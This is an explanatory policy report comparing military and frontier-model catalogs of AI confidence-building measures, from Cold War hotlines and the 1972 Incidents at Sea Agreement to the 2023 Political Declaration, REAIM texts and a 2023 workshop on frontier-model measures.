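# Military and Frontier-Model Catalogs of AI Confidence-Building Measures: How They Differ and Where They Could Merge

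## Confidence-building measures and the two kinds of AI catalog

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that states take, usually voluntarily, to keep misunderstanding from leading them into conflict. Examples include a hotline between two capitals and advance notice of a military exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War, and states have since extended it to other fields, including cyber security and outer space. Since about 2020, researchers and governments have also published two kinds of catalogs listing CBMs for artificial intelligence. Military catalogs cover AI in weapons, military decisions and nuclear command, while frontier catalogs cover the most capable general-purpose AI models, whoever uses them.

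### CBMs, arms control and verification

The standard United Nations definition describes CBMs by their purposes: to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. They do this mainly by correcting false perceptions, as Puscas explains in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The usual concern is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict worsens although no side intended it to. A state rarely knows for certain what its rival can do or intends to do, and in a crisis it may assume the worst and act on that.

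*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, reserves the term "arms control" for agreements to forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons or features of weapons. A confidence-building measure (CBM) normally leaves both arsenals unchanged. Washington says it agreed with Beijing in September 2026 on a dialogue on advanced AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats both as CBMs because they restrain neither country's AI development and come with no means of enforcement or verification. The two terms have not always been kept separate. When the White House (1963) announced the hotline to Moscow, it called the line a step forward "in arms control and disarmament".

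Verification means checking whether a state is keeping a commitment, and it can serve both arms control and CBMs. A treaty that limits weapons usually needs it, since a state that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Many CBMs do not need it. For example, states can tell whether a hotline works without sending inspectors. Other CBMs include verification, as the Stockholm Document of 1986, a European agreement on military activities, did. The distinction matters for AI because outsiders cannot see the programming of an autonomous system. They can see how it behaves, which Horowitz and Scharre regard as an advantage of rules about behavior over limits on the technology itself.

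Puscas notes that states met stern political reactions when they suddenly dropped long-standing practices, so even legally voluntary measures come to carry an expectation of compliance.

### The four types

Horowitz and Scharre sort CBMs into four types adapted from Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004, first published in 1996). The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures*, a public repository of tested measures, gives examples of each type.

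- Information-sharing and communication covers facts that states exchange, such as military budgets or calendars of exercises, and the lines over which they exchange them.
- Inspection and observer measures let a rival look for itself. A state may invite foreign officers to watch its maneuvers or a demonstration of a new weapon, or allow surveillance flights over its territory.
- Rules of the road tell forces how to behave when they meet, for instance when an aircraft strays across a border.
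- Limits on readiness and operations restrain what forces do. A state may hold fewer large exercises, take weapons off alert or, more modestly, cover the barrels of its artillery and ship guns.

Limits on operations come close to arms control, but they mostly govern how states use their forces rather than whether they have them. The Vienna Document of 1999, another European agreement, restricts how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold over three years, but lets the state keep its troops and tanks. Even so, Puscas finds that states have promoted constraints less often in multilateral talks than transparency or cooperation measures.

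Other authors categorize the measures differently. The UN repository has five categories, including one for military constraints. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on general-purpose models, draws its categories from the UN list but has none for constraints. Comparing catalogs by their headings alone will therefore show differences that come partly from how the measures are classified.

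### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. Meanwhile, each leader could only guess whether the other's latest move was a threat, an accident or the start of an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union had worried about accidental war before the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and in 1962 both governments proposed better communication between heads of government in their draft treaties on general disarmament. But the Soviet draft tied this proposal to the rest of its disarmament program. After the crisis, the United States suggested that states could adopt such measures separately, and the two governments signed the hotline agreement on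 June 20, 1963.

The line was a telegraph circuit with teleprinters at each end, not the red telephone of legend. Each side wrote in its own language. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the designers avoided voice because leaders on a telephone would have depended on rapid translation, whereas text gave them time to read carefully before they answered. The line still cut communication time from hours to minutes.

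The hotline between Washington and Moscow reduced uncertainty about intentions. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Washington used it to explain American warship movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have read as hostile. The two governments used the line almost two dozen times during that war, partly to reassure each other that neither wished to join the fighting.

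The hotline benefited both rivals because both would have suffered in an accidental nuclear war. Neither had to give up a weapon or reveal a secret to get it, and each could still choose to go to war. It helped in 1967 because the sender had good reason to be honest and the receiver had good reason to believe the message, even though the hotline could not prove that the message was true.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

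Through the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed one another at sea, passed dangerously close and sometimes collided. A captain who saw an aircraft fly straight at the ship could not be sure whether it was harassment or an attack.

The agreement gave both navies rules for such encounters. The main ones, according to FAS, required surveillance ships to keep a safe distance and crews to use accepted international signals when maneuvering near each other, and barred each side from simulating attacks on the other's ships or aircraft. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger shipping or flights. Naval attachés passed on information about incidents, and delegations met once a year to review the record. These rules made ordinary behavior easier to recognize. They also made a mock attack more informative, because it now broke an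 agreed rule.

The Soviet Union at first rebuffed American offers to talk, but accepted in 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three main reasons for the change and think fear of escalation probably weighed most, although the evidence does not allow a precise ranking. The Soviet exercise Okean 70 had put more than 200 vessels to sea, and with so many ships close together, a single incident could draw in other ships before Moscow and Washington could react. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that naval leaders doubted whether some of their young commanders had the maturity and ship-handling skill for these encounters.

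The second reason was a new balance in spying. Early in the Cold War, the United States had a clear advantage in collecting intelligence by air and sea. By the time of the talks, Soviet ships and aircraft were collecting it too, off both American coasts, and were just as exposed to harassment. Rules let both sides keep watching each other at less risk. The last reason was détente, the improvement in political relations at the time.

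The agreement came out of separate naval talks, although Horowitz and Scharre describe it as part of the SALT I arms control accord. FAS points out that it did not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either force. The agreement also survived a bad period in relations. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet forces had violated the rules six times in eight days around one American ship. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then treat the accord as breached, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) recounts that the delegation went but declined the customary lavish social program outside the capital.

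The reviews changed what both navies did. Secretary of the Navy John Lehman said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft met Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Privacy probably made these concessions easier. The U.S. Naval Institute describes meetings away from the media at which a Soviet admiral could admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the agreement. In 1985 Lehman reported far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement may not explain the whole decline, because incidents had also fallen sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before there were any rules, and then risen again.

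### Helsinki, and a case where rules were not enough

These bilateral successes helped turn practical arrangements into a recognized diplomatic method. *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which thirty-five states concluded at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe on August 1 of that year, brought the concept of CBMs into diplomatic language. The participants feared that a large exercise might hide preparations for a surprise attack, so they agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 or more troops 21 days ahead. The commitment was political and not legally binding.

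The method does not transfer automatically. The United States and China signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, yet in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and further confrontations at sea followed. Redden and Saunders argue that the existing rules were adequate, at least for ships. China regarded American surveillance near its coast as illegitimate and was using the risk of an accident to discourage it. CBMs can clear up misunderstandings but do little to reduce a danger that one side creates deliberately.

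Desjardins, whose work the four types draw on, warned against pursuing CBMs uncritically and argued that the idea had been oversold. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) likewise judge that Cold War measures will probably fail when applied to AI unless states adapt them to present conditions.

### The technical terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Documents from 2023 often use the broader term "foundation model", which covers any model trained on vast amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks.

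Model evaluation is a structured test of what a general-purpose model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. For example, an evaluator might check whether a model knows enough nuclear physics to help a bomb-maker, and separately whether it refuses to help. Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or do harm to find its weaknesses.

Test and evaluation is the military's name for the procedures that check whether a system works safely and as intended before forces receive it. Despite the similar name, it differs from model evaluation because military testers normally have an intended use to test against, while developers of a general-purpose model may not know what it can do until they have trained and probed it.

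Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn leaders of an attack and let them order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet system, ignored a false alarm of an American nuclear attack. Horowitz and Scharre cite the episode to show the value of human judgment in a crisis.

### The two families

A document belongs to one of the families if it contains a named list of measures meant to lower risk between states. This leaves out general statements of AI ethics, rules that govern only a company and its customers, and essays that recommend CBMs without naming any. The main catalogs, by date, are:

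- January 2021, military: the CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre.
- October 2021, military: *Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures*, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *The Washington Quarterly*.
- February 2023, military: the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.
- August 2023, frontier: the proceedings by Shoker and colleagues, from a workshop that the AI company OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California.
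- July 2024, across both: the UNIDIR study by Puscas, which covers AI in international security generally and not only its military uses.

Comparing these documents raises three questions. How do the measures in the military and frontier catalogs differ, apart from vocabulary? Why did authors who drew on the same Cold War precedents produce separate lists? Which measures could states combine, by what steps and at what risk?

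## What the military catalogs ask of states

Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 report for CNAS is the earliest and fullest of the military catalogs. They describe 13 measures and discuss the drawbacks of each. They offer the measures as ideas for further study and do not advocate any.

The 13 measures fall into three groups. Four are broad measures meant to get states to discuss military AI and agree on principles. Seven address the limits of the technology, which in 2021 often performed well in the laboratory but failed when conditions changed. The last two concern nuclear weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic. Governments have since published their own lists, which focus more on steps a state can take at home.

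### Norms, dialogue and a code of conduct

A state can begin alone by publishing the principles its forces will follow when they use AI. The US Department of Defense did this in early 2020, when it adopted five principles stating that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Publishing principles addresses the danger that militaries will adopt AI carelessly. It shows other governments that senior officials know the technology can fail, and it gives cautious officials inside the ministry something to cite. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that a state whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles loses credibility and may discredit the norm as well, especially if other states do not object.

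Track II dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without representing their governments, were already under way in 2021. Each side's experts learn how the other side thinks about military AI, and some of them may later take government jobs. Participants can't commit their governments to anything, which makes the talks safe to hold but limits what they can achieve.

Direct talks between armed forces can deal with actual deployments. A military that sends an autonomous vehicle into a contested area could tell the other side what to expect, and the other side could ask about any of its actions that looked threatening. Officers could also raise worries about automation in nuclear forces. Because the talks are private, both sides feel less pressure to look strong. But the talks, like military hotlines in the past, are hardest to hold when trust is low, which is when states need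 them most.

A code of conduct would put shared principles in writing, probably without legal force, so that states had a better idea of how others were adopting AI. It could include any of the other measures. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague code could reduce momentum for more specific measures, and that negotiators could fall out over details and start rival talks elsewhere, as has arguably happened with rules for cyberspace. They also note that a state that held back because it trusted the code would be exposed if others cheated. Democracies may run more of this risk, because their bureaucracies tend to make sure that the state keeps its agreements. They therefore expect states to prefer an informal code that does not restrain their capabilities. States could sign such a code without giving up much, so a signature would do little to reassure a worried rival.

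### Testing and safety research

Militaries may field AI before testing it properly because they expect their rivals to do the same. Each might prefer to test for longer but fears falling behind. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety and suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. An accident with a badly tested system could start a crisis or make one worse.

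The simplest measure is for national leaders to say publicly that military AI must pass strict tests, ideally while also funding the institutions that do the testing. The paper argues that experiments and tests are how developers find accident risks in the first place, in reply to the possible objection that too much emphasis on testing discourages experiments. It accepts that the balance changes in wartime, when a delay in fielding a weapon can itself lead to deaths, and that some governments may neglect the testing they praise in public.

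A state could go further and publish how it tests military AI without revealing what its systems can do. The United States has set a precedent with legal reviews of weapons. It urges other states to carry out stringent reviews but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons.

States could also agree on international standards for good testing, building on those that companies and public bodies have developed for civilian AI. No one could enforce these standards or verify compliance, but like-minded states would have a common reference point. The main drawback of both measures is that an adversary might learn to field more reliable weapons.

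Shared civilian research on AI safety is the least military item in the catalog. Scientists from rival countries would work together on a problem both countries want to solve, much as American and Soviet scientists did for the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975. The work could bring technical benefits and also make other political cooperation easier. But knowledge about AI is general-purpose, so a civilian advance in safety could also improve an adversary's weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest limiting this risk by carefully defining the scope of the research.

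All of these measures reduce the risk of war only indirectly. A published procedure shows that a state has rules for testing, but a rival cannot tell whether engineers followed them for a particular weapon.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz and Scharre devote the most space to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It addresses the danger of autonomous systems meeting rival forces in places where opposing militaries already operate close together, such as the South China Sea or the India-Pakistan border.

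A human officer in such a place can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and use judgment when something unexpected happens, but the autonomous systems of 2021 could not. A system might do exactly what its programmers specified and still do something its commander would never have ordered. If it had lost contact with its controllers, nobody could call it back. When an autonomous ship opens fire, the forces under attack also cannot easily tell whether a government gave the order or the software reacted to a situation its designers had not foreseen.

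Autonomous systems could also trigger unexpected reactions in each other. Algorithms have done this in financial markets, and Horowitz and Scharre note that even quite simple ones can. In one of their examples, algorithms drove the price of a book about flies above $23 million on Amazon.

Under the agreement, states would write down how their autonomous aircraft and vessels should behave when they meet foreign forces. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through military channels when questions arose, and perhaps open a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement could be useful without legal force, but it would probably have to be in writing so that everyone knew what to expect.

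The paper also draws on a much older precedent than the 1972 agreement, maritime prize law. These rules for ships in wartime began in the 12th century and developed more fully in Europe between the 15th and 19th. They covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to identify themselves, when a captain could use force or seize cargo, and the captain's responsibility for the safety of a captured crew. Governments needed such rules because they could not direct a warship or privateer once it was at sea. A state that sends out an autonomous vessel without a reliable communication link is in a similar position.

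Outsiders can observe an autonomous vessel's behavior but not its code, so whether they can check compliance with a rule depends on how states word it. Observers could check whether autonomous vessels keep a certain distance from foreign warships, but not whether a human approves every shot, because a vessel may look the same from outside whether or not a human controls it.

Detecting a violation does not prevent the next one, so the ideal rules would be self-enforcing, meaning that a state would harm its own interests by breaking them. The laws of war already contain some rules of this kind. One is the ban on killing enemies who try to surrender, since an army that does so encourages the enemy to fight to the end.

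A state could introduce a rule by itself. It might announce that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. Other states would then have a reason to leave the ships alone, and if every state adopted the same policy, the result could be stable. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that one will drive on the right side of the road and suggesting that others do the same, which works as long as everyone mainly wants to avoid a crash. The policy also depends on the ships recognizing attacks correctly, because a ship that mistook a sensor fault for incoming fire would shoot at someone who had done nothing.

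Rules of this kind fail when one side gains by breaking them. The paper's example is the submarine in the First World War. Submarines were highly effective against shipping, but they had to surface to comply with prize law, which exposed them to attack. States had tried to regulate submarines earlier in the century, but the rules did not adapt to the new weapon and the incentive to break them was too strong. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

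Autonomous weapons could bring back the same problem. A promise not to fire first is easy to keep while nobody expects a war. In a crisis, a navy that believes the first salvo will decide the battle has a strong reason to break that promise, particularly if the ship at risk is expensive and not a cheap drone. Rules on observable behavior are therefore most likely to hold in peacetime and early in a dispute, which are also the settings Horowitz and Scharre have most in mind.

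A state's announcements must also be believable to other states. For example, a government might claim that its autonomous systems will start a war in response to some action and that no leader could stop them. The authors doubt that other states would believe this claim.

The evidence is mixed on whether the United States and China could agree on such rules. Incidents between them continued despite a 1998 maritime agreement and a 2014 agreement on air and sea encounters. But in February 2020, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military argued for confidence-building measures between the two countries, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

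### Markings and off-limits areas

Two further measures could form part of an incidents agreement or stand alone. In the first, militaries would mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show others how much each system can do without a human. Fighter pilots already send a similar signal when they tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. The rival can see the missiles, but could not tell by looking whether a light that means "autonomous" is accurate, so states may use the markings to deceive unless they have strong reasons to be truthful.

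Even honest markings of a system's level of autonomy could mislead. These levels are hard to define, especially for a system that can switch between modes. Operators have sometimes caused accidents because they misunderstood their own equipment, and a foreign observer would know less about it than they do. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as having no clear signal.

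In the second measure, states would keep autonomous systems out of places where an unexpected encounter would be especially dangerous. These could include demilitarized zones, airliner flight paths, and waters or airspace that more than one country claims. But a government that agrees to stay out of a disputed area may appear to weaken its claim to it. The authors therefore think the measure is most likely to work where states already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements to keep their forces apart, which leaves out some of the places that need it most.

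### Nuclear weapons

The first nuclear measure is an agreement that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. A malfunction in such a system could start a nuclear war without any human deciding to launch.

Some states may see value in automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which reportedly worked in part as a dead hand, to ensure it could strike back after losing its leadership. Leaders who trust such a system may feel less pressure to strike first or to act on an uncertain or false warning, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. Horowitz and Scharre also accept that a state could sign the agreement and cheat. They think this would do little harm to the others, since most states would sign only if they already kept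 humans in control for their own reasons. By the same reasoning, the agreement would directly change few states' practice. It would be useful mainly for reassuring other states and opening a discussion with newer nuclear powers about how they make launch decisions.

The second nuclear measure would ban uninhabited launch platforms, meaning submarines, bombers or fighters that carry nuclear weapons without a crew and can return to base. Missiles and bombs also fly without a crew but would remain legal, because they only carry the warhead to its target after a launch decision. A crew on the platform is an extra safeguard if the software fails or an enemy hacks the communication links. As far as the authors knew in 2021, no state had deployed such a platform, and they expected states to give up more easily something they did not yet have. The objection again concerns retaliation, because an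 uninhabited craft can stay in the air or hidden at sea for longer than a crewed one. Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed uninhabited undersea vehicle.

The ban on fielding crewless nuclear bombers fits poorly in a catalog of CBMs, because it counts as arms control under Horowitz and Scharre's own definition. They describe the ban as a commitment to avoid a dangerous application, which states could reverse if they later considered the application both necessary and safe.

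### The Political Declaration of 2023

On February 16, 2023, the US State Department unveiled its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The declaration extends the Defense Department's principles to other countries and has no legal force. A revised version followed in November 2023, with ten measures:

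- Three concern organization. States put the principles into practice in their armed forces, take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI lawful, and have senior officials oversee applications whose failure would have grave consequences.
- Two concern people. Personnel take appropriate care, and those who use AI or approve its use learn its limits, so that they do not simply accept whatever the machine recommends.
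- Five concern the systems. Developers reduce unintended bias, keep their methods and data open to audit, define each system's uses, test it rigorously throughout its life, and build in safeguards such as the ability to switch it off.

Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons. Steene, a policy adviser at the Pentagon, helped develop the declaration.

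Compared with the 2021 list, the declaration adds practical detail on how a ministry should manage AI: legal review, senior oversight, training and audits. It also turns the idea of a code of conduct into a document that states can endorse. But it contains no rules for encounters between forces, no markings, no off-limits areas and no channel for incidents. According to Steene and Jenks, its transparency measure requires that a state's own defense personnel be able to audit its systems, but not that anyone outside the defense establishment can. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures and to keep talking to one another, but a rival would learn about the rest only from what they chose to publish.

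Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve points of the February text. The main changes by November were as follows.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | States adopt and implement the declaration's own principles and release "appropriate information" on how they do so |
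| Human judgment | Appropriate care includes appropriate levels of human judgment | The measure on appropriate care no longer mentions human judgment, though the one on training does |
| Audits | Methods, data sources and documentation are auditable | A state's own defense personnel can see and audit them |
| Switching systems off | States design systems so that someone can deactivate them | Deactivation is one example of an appropriate safeguard |
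| Protection of civilians | No specific measure | States consider how AI could improve it |
| Exports | Talks should cover how the practices apply to exports of military AI | No mention |

The State Department dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear use and moved the point on continued talks into a separate set of commitments. These two changes reduced the list from twelve points to ten. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that some states were reluctant to support the declaration because they read the sentence on nuclear use as legitimizing nuclear weapons. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that governments were willing to let machines launch nuclear weapons.

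The revision helped the United States find partners. According to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), no other country had publicly signed the February draft. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons had also attacked the draft. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in a journal of the American Society of International Law, quotes a Stop Killer Robots official who called it an attempt to undermine the treaty effort.

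On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. By March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states, 54 had done so, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Participants planned three working groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Palayer and Bruun counted 58 endorsing states by the end of 2024. China, whose confidence the United States might most want to gain, was not among the endorsing states when the South China Morning Post reported on them in November 2023.

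By 2026 the declaration's standing depended heavily on continued US interest. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record that the UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI still listed the declaration among the main state-led initiatives. In December 2025, however, the United States voted against two General Assembly resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and one on military AI. The State Department has also merged the bureau that published the declaration into a new one, according to Senate testimony by DiNanno (2026), a senior department official. Neither step withdraws the declaration, but its working groups need governments to convene them, and the United States, which created them, has become less willing to support international texts on military AI.

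### What later texts added

For Puscas's 2024 study, UNIDIR presented a tentative list of possible measures, some narrow and some broad, to a group of UN member states in a workshop and a survey. Puscas meant the list to start a discussion about priorities and what states would be comfortable with. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, had judged the appeal of their measures mostly from published statements and past agreements.

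The study also explains why so many governments with opposite aims can support CBMs in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Puscas found that these talks had hardly touched on what the measures would contain. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement insist that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty. Türkiye wants to prioritize CBMs as part of a step-by-step approach, and the United Kingdom argues that a treaty could not do what CBMs do.

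States could start with terminology. In 2013, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed on voluntary cyber security measures that included sharing lists of their national terms and working toward a common glossary. The 2021 catalog has no such measure, although it notes that "levels of autonomy" is a murky idea and that disagreement over basic definitions has held back norms in cyberspace.

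The REAIM summits have produced a document each time. The latest, *Pathways to Action*, came out of the summit at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In it, REAIM (2026) lists four kinds of CBM for military AI:

- sharing information on national policies, oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments;
- joint seminars, table-top exercises and exchanges of lessons learned;
- visits to facilities or centers of excellence;
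- crisis-communication arrangements.

The main addition is visits by rivals, which none of the 13 measures of 2021 provides for, even though inspection and observation is one of the four types of CBM that Horowitz and Scharre start from. Visiting officers could see how the hosts train their operators or test their equipment, though not what a system's code will do in a crisis. REAIM also encourages each government to name an official who coordinates responsible use of AI, and calls for directories of contact points, so a government worried about an incident would know whom to call.

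The wording is cautious throughout. States would explore visits "where feasible and consistent with national security" and consider crisis communication. Even so, fewer governments endorsed this document than its predecessors. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 57 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed to the 2023 call to action in The Hague. In 2024, 63 governments endorsed the Seoul summit's *Blueprint for Action*, but China did not.

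RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements of *Pathways to Action* in late February 2026, with neither the United States nor China among them (RSIS, 2026). Spain's Foreign Ministry has since listed 45 (*A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). Of the states with nuclear weapons, only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are on the list. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

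### Human control of nuclear use after 2023

The Seoul *Blueprint for Action* of September 2024 called for human control and involvement in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. This wording was close to the sentence that the United States had removed from the draft of its own declaration. China did not sign the Blueprint.

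At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement comes closest to putting the first nuclear measure of 2021 into practice. Unlike the American declaration and the Seoul document, it was a joint statement by two nuclear rivals. It included no means of verification, but as Horowitz and Scharre had argued, a state that wants human control for its own reasons may not need to verify what others do before committing.

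The Lima statement is narrower than the American draft of February 2023. The draft covered actions critical to "informing" a decision about using nuclear weapons as well as actions critical to carrying it out, so it would have applied to systems that detect an attack and advise leaders. Biden and Xi addressed only the decision itself. A president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles has still made the decision personally. The 2021 report discusses this danger and urges caution about AI in early warning, because people tend to trust machines too readily and past warning systems have a history of false alarms. But neither of its two nuclear measures covers early warning.

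Wider agreement has been slow. Palayer and Bruun point out that the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, carried over much of the Seoul document but left out its reference to weapons of mass destruction. In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. The *Pathways to Action* of 2026 does not mention nuclear weapons.

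## What the frontier-model catalogs ask of states and companies

The military catalogs address governments, which own the weapons and command the forces. Private companies develop most frontier models, so frontier catalogs have to include measures for companies as well. The founding frontier catalog is the August 2023 proceedings by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues. Later catalogs, several by scientists from China and the West, place more emphasis on independent evaluation and on red lines that no AI system may cross.

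### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI and the Berkeley lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who heard presentations and then split into groups to design measures. Of the 23 people named in the proceedings, ten worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The other 13 came from Berkeley and from American and British research centers. None gave a Chinese or Russian affiliation, although some participants chose to stay anonymous. The list of measures therefore mainly shows what Western experts thought their countries' rivals might accept.

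The participants concentrated on three harms: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperceptions that AI makes worse. They favored CBMs partly because states can revise a voluntary measure more easily than a treaty as the technology changes. The UN talks on conventional weapons also did not cover general-purpose models, which could still influence a conflict.

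The proceedings list seven measures and discuss an unlisted eighth, the sharing of policies and procedures. Shoker and colleagues write that either companies or governments can carry out the measures, but they often don't say which should. The table follows their examples.

| Measure | Who would act | What they would disclose, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Governments | Who or what caused an alarming event, and which acts they would not tolerate, to a rival government |
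| Incident sharing | Companies and governments, perhaps through a third party | Dangerous model behavior and misuse, to the other participants |
| System cards | Companies | A model's intended uses, limits and red-teaming results, to the public |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Companies, and governments for their own material | That AI produced or altered some content, to anyone who checks |
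| Policies and procedures | Governments | How they test and approve AI systems, to other governments or the public |
| Collaborative red-teaming | Companies and governments | A model's weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, to those taking part |
| Table-top exercises | Governments and outside experts | How each side would respond to a crisis, to those taking part |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Companies | Requests that a model should refuse, and tests of whether it does, to other companies |

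### Hotlines and incident sharing

The workshop's case for hotlines starts from the difficulty of telling who or what made a decision. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft, and the crew continued to believe this after the system corrected itself. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and did not speak up. A foreign government faced with this mix of human and machine error cannot easily tell whether the attack was deliberate, but it could use a hotline to ask.

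The participants envisioned a link between rival states that would build on existing military hotlines. They conceded that the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers attributed the refusal to Chinese officers' view of CBMs as a disadvantage. Another thought that Chinese officers mainly want to avoid blame for a mistake. The authors also warn that with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

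They conclude that a hotline may work only if both governments already agree that the models are dangerous and that CBMs reduce the danger. Joint red-teaming, exercises and incident sharing could provide the evidence for that agreement. The 1963 hotline did not need this groundwork because both governments had just learned from the Cuban missile crisis what an accidental war could do to them.

Incident sharing is common in aviation, health care and cyber security, where operators report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Public databases of AI incidents existed in 2023 but consisted mostly of press reports. The participants suggested a comparable database for international security incidents caused by foundation models.

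The participants did not settle what counts as an "incident". It could be a dangerous new capability, such as the ability to design a biochemical agent, or large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The definition affects who can report an incident. Outsiders may find traces of a disinformation campaign, but the developer may be the only one who knows about a capability found in testing, and reporting it would give competitors valuable information about the model. The participants also could not say why anyone would join, or how members could ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

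Other industries handle these problems with anonymous data, trusted third parties, nondisclosure agreements and audits. Companies could begin with informal meetings. A fuller system might need an international body with enough money and staff to check the information it receives, similar to the computer emergency response teams that deal with cyber attacks.

### System cards, watermarks and procedures

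A system card is a developer's published account of a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red-teaming. Outsiders can use it to learn what a model can do without getting access to the model or enough detail to copy it. For models in military use, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover the risk that operators rely on the system too much. This would help outsiders interpret the system's behavior after an accident. They mention the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which a 2021 UN report described as a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in Libya. Experts disagreed about that description, partly because outsiders could not tell how much the drone had done by itself.

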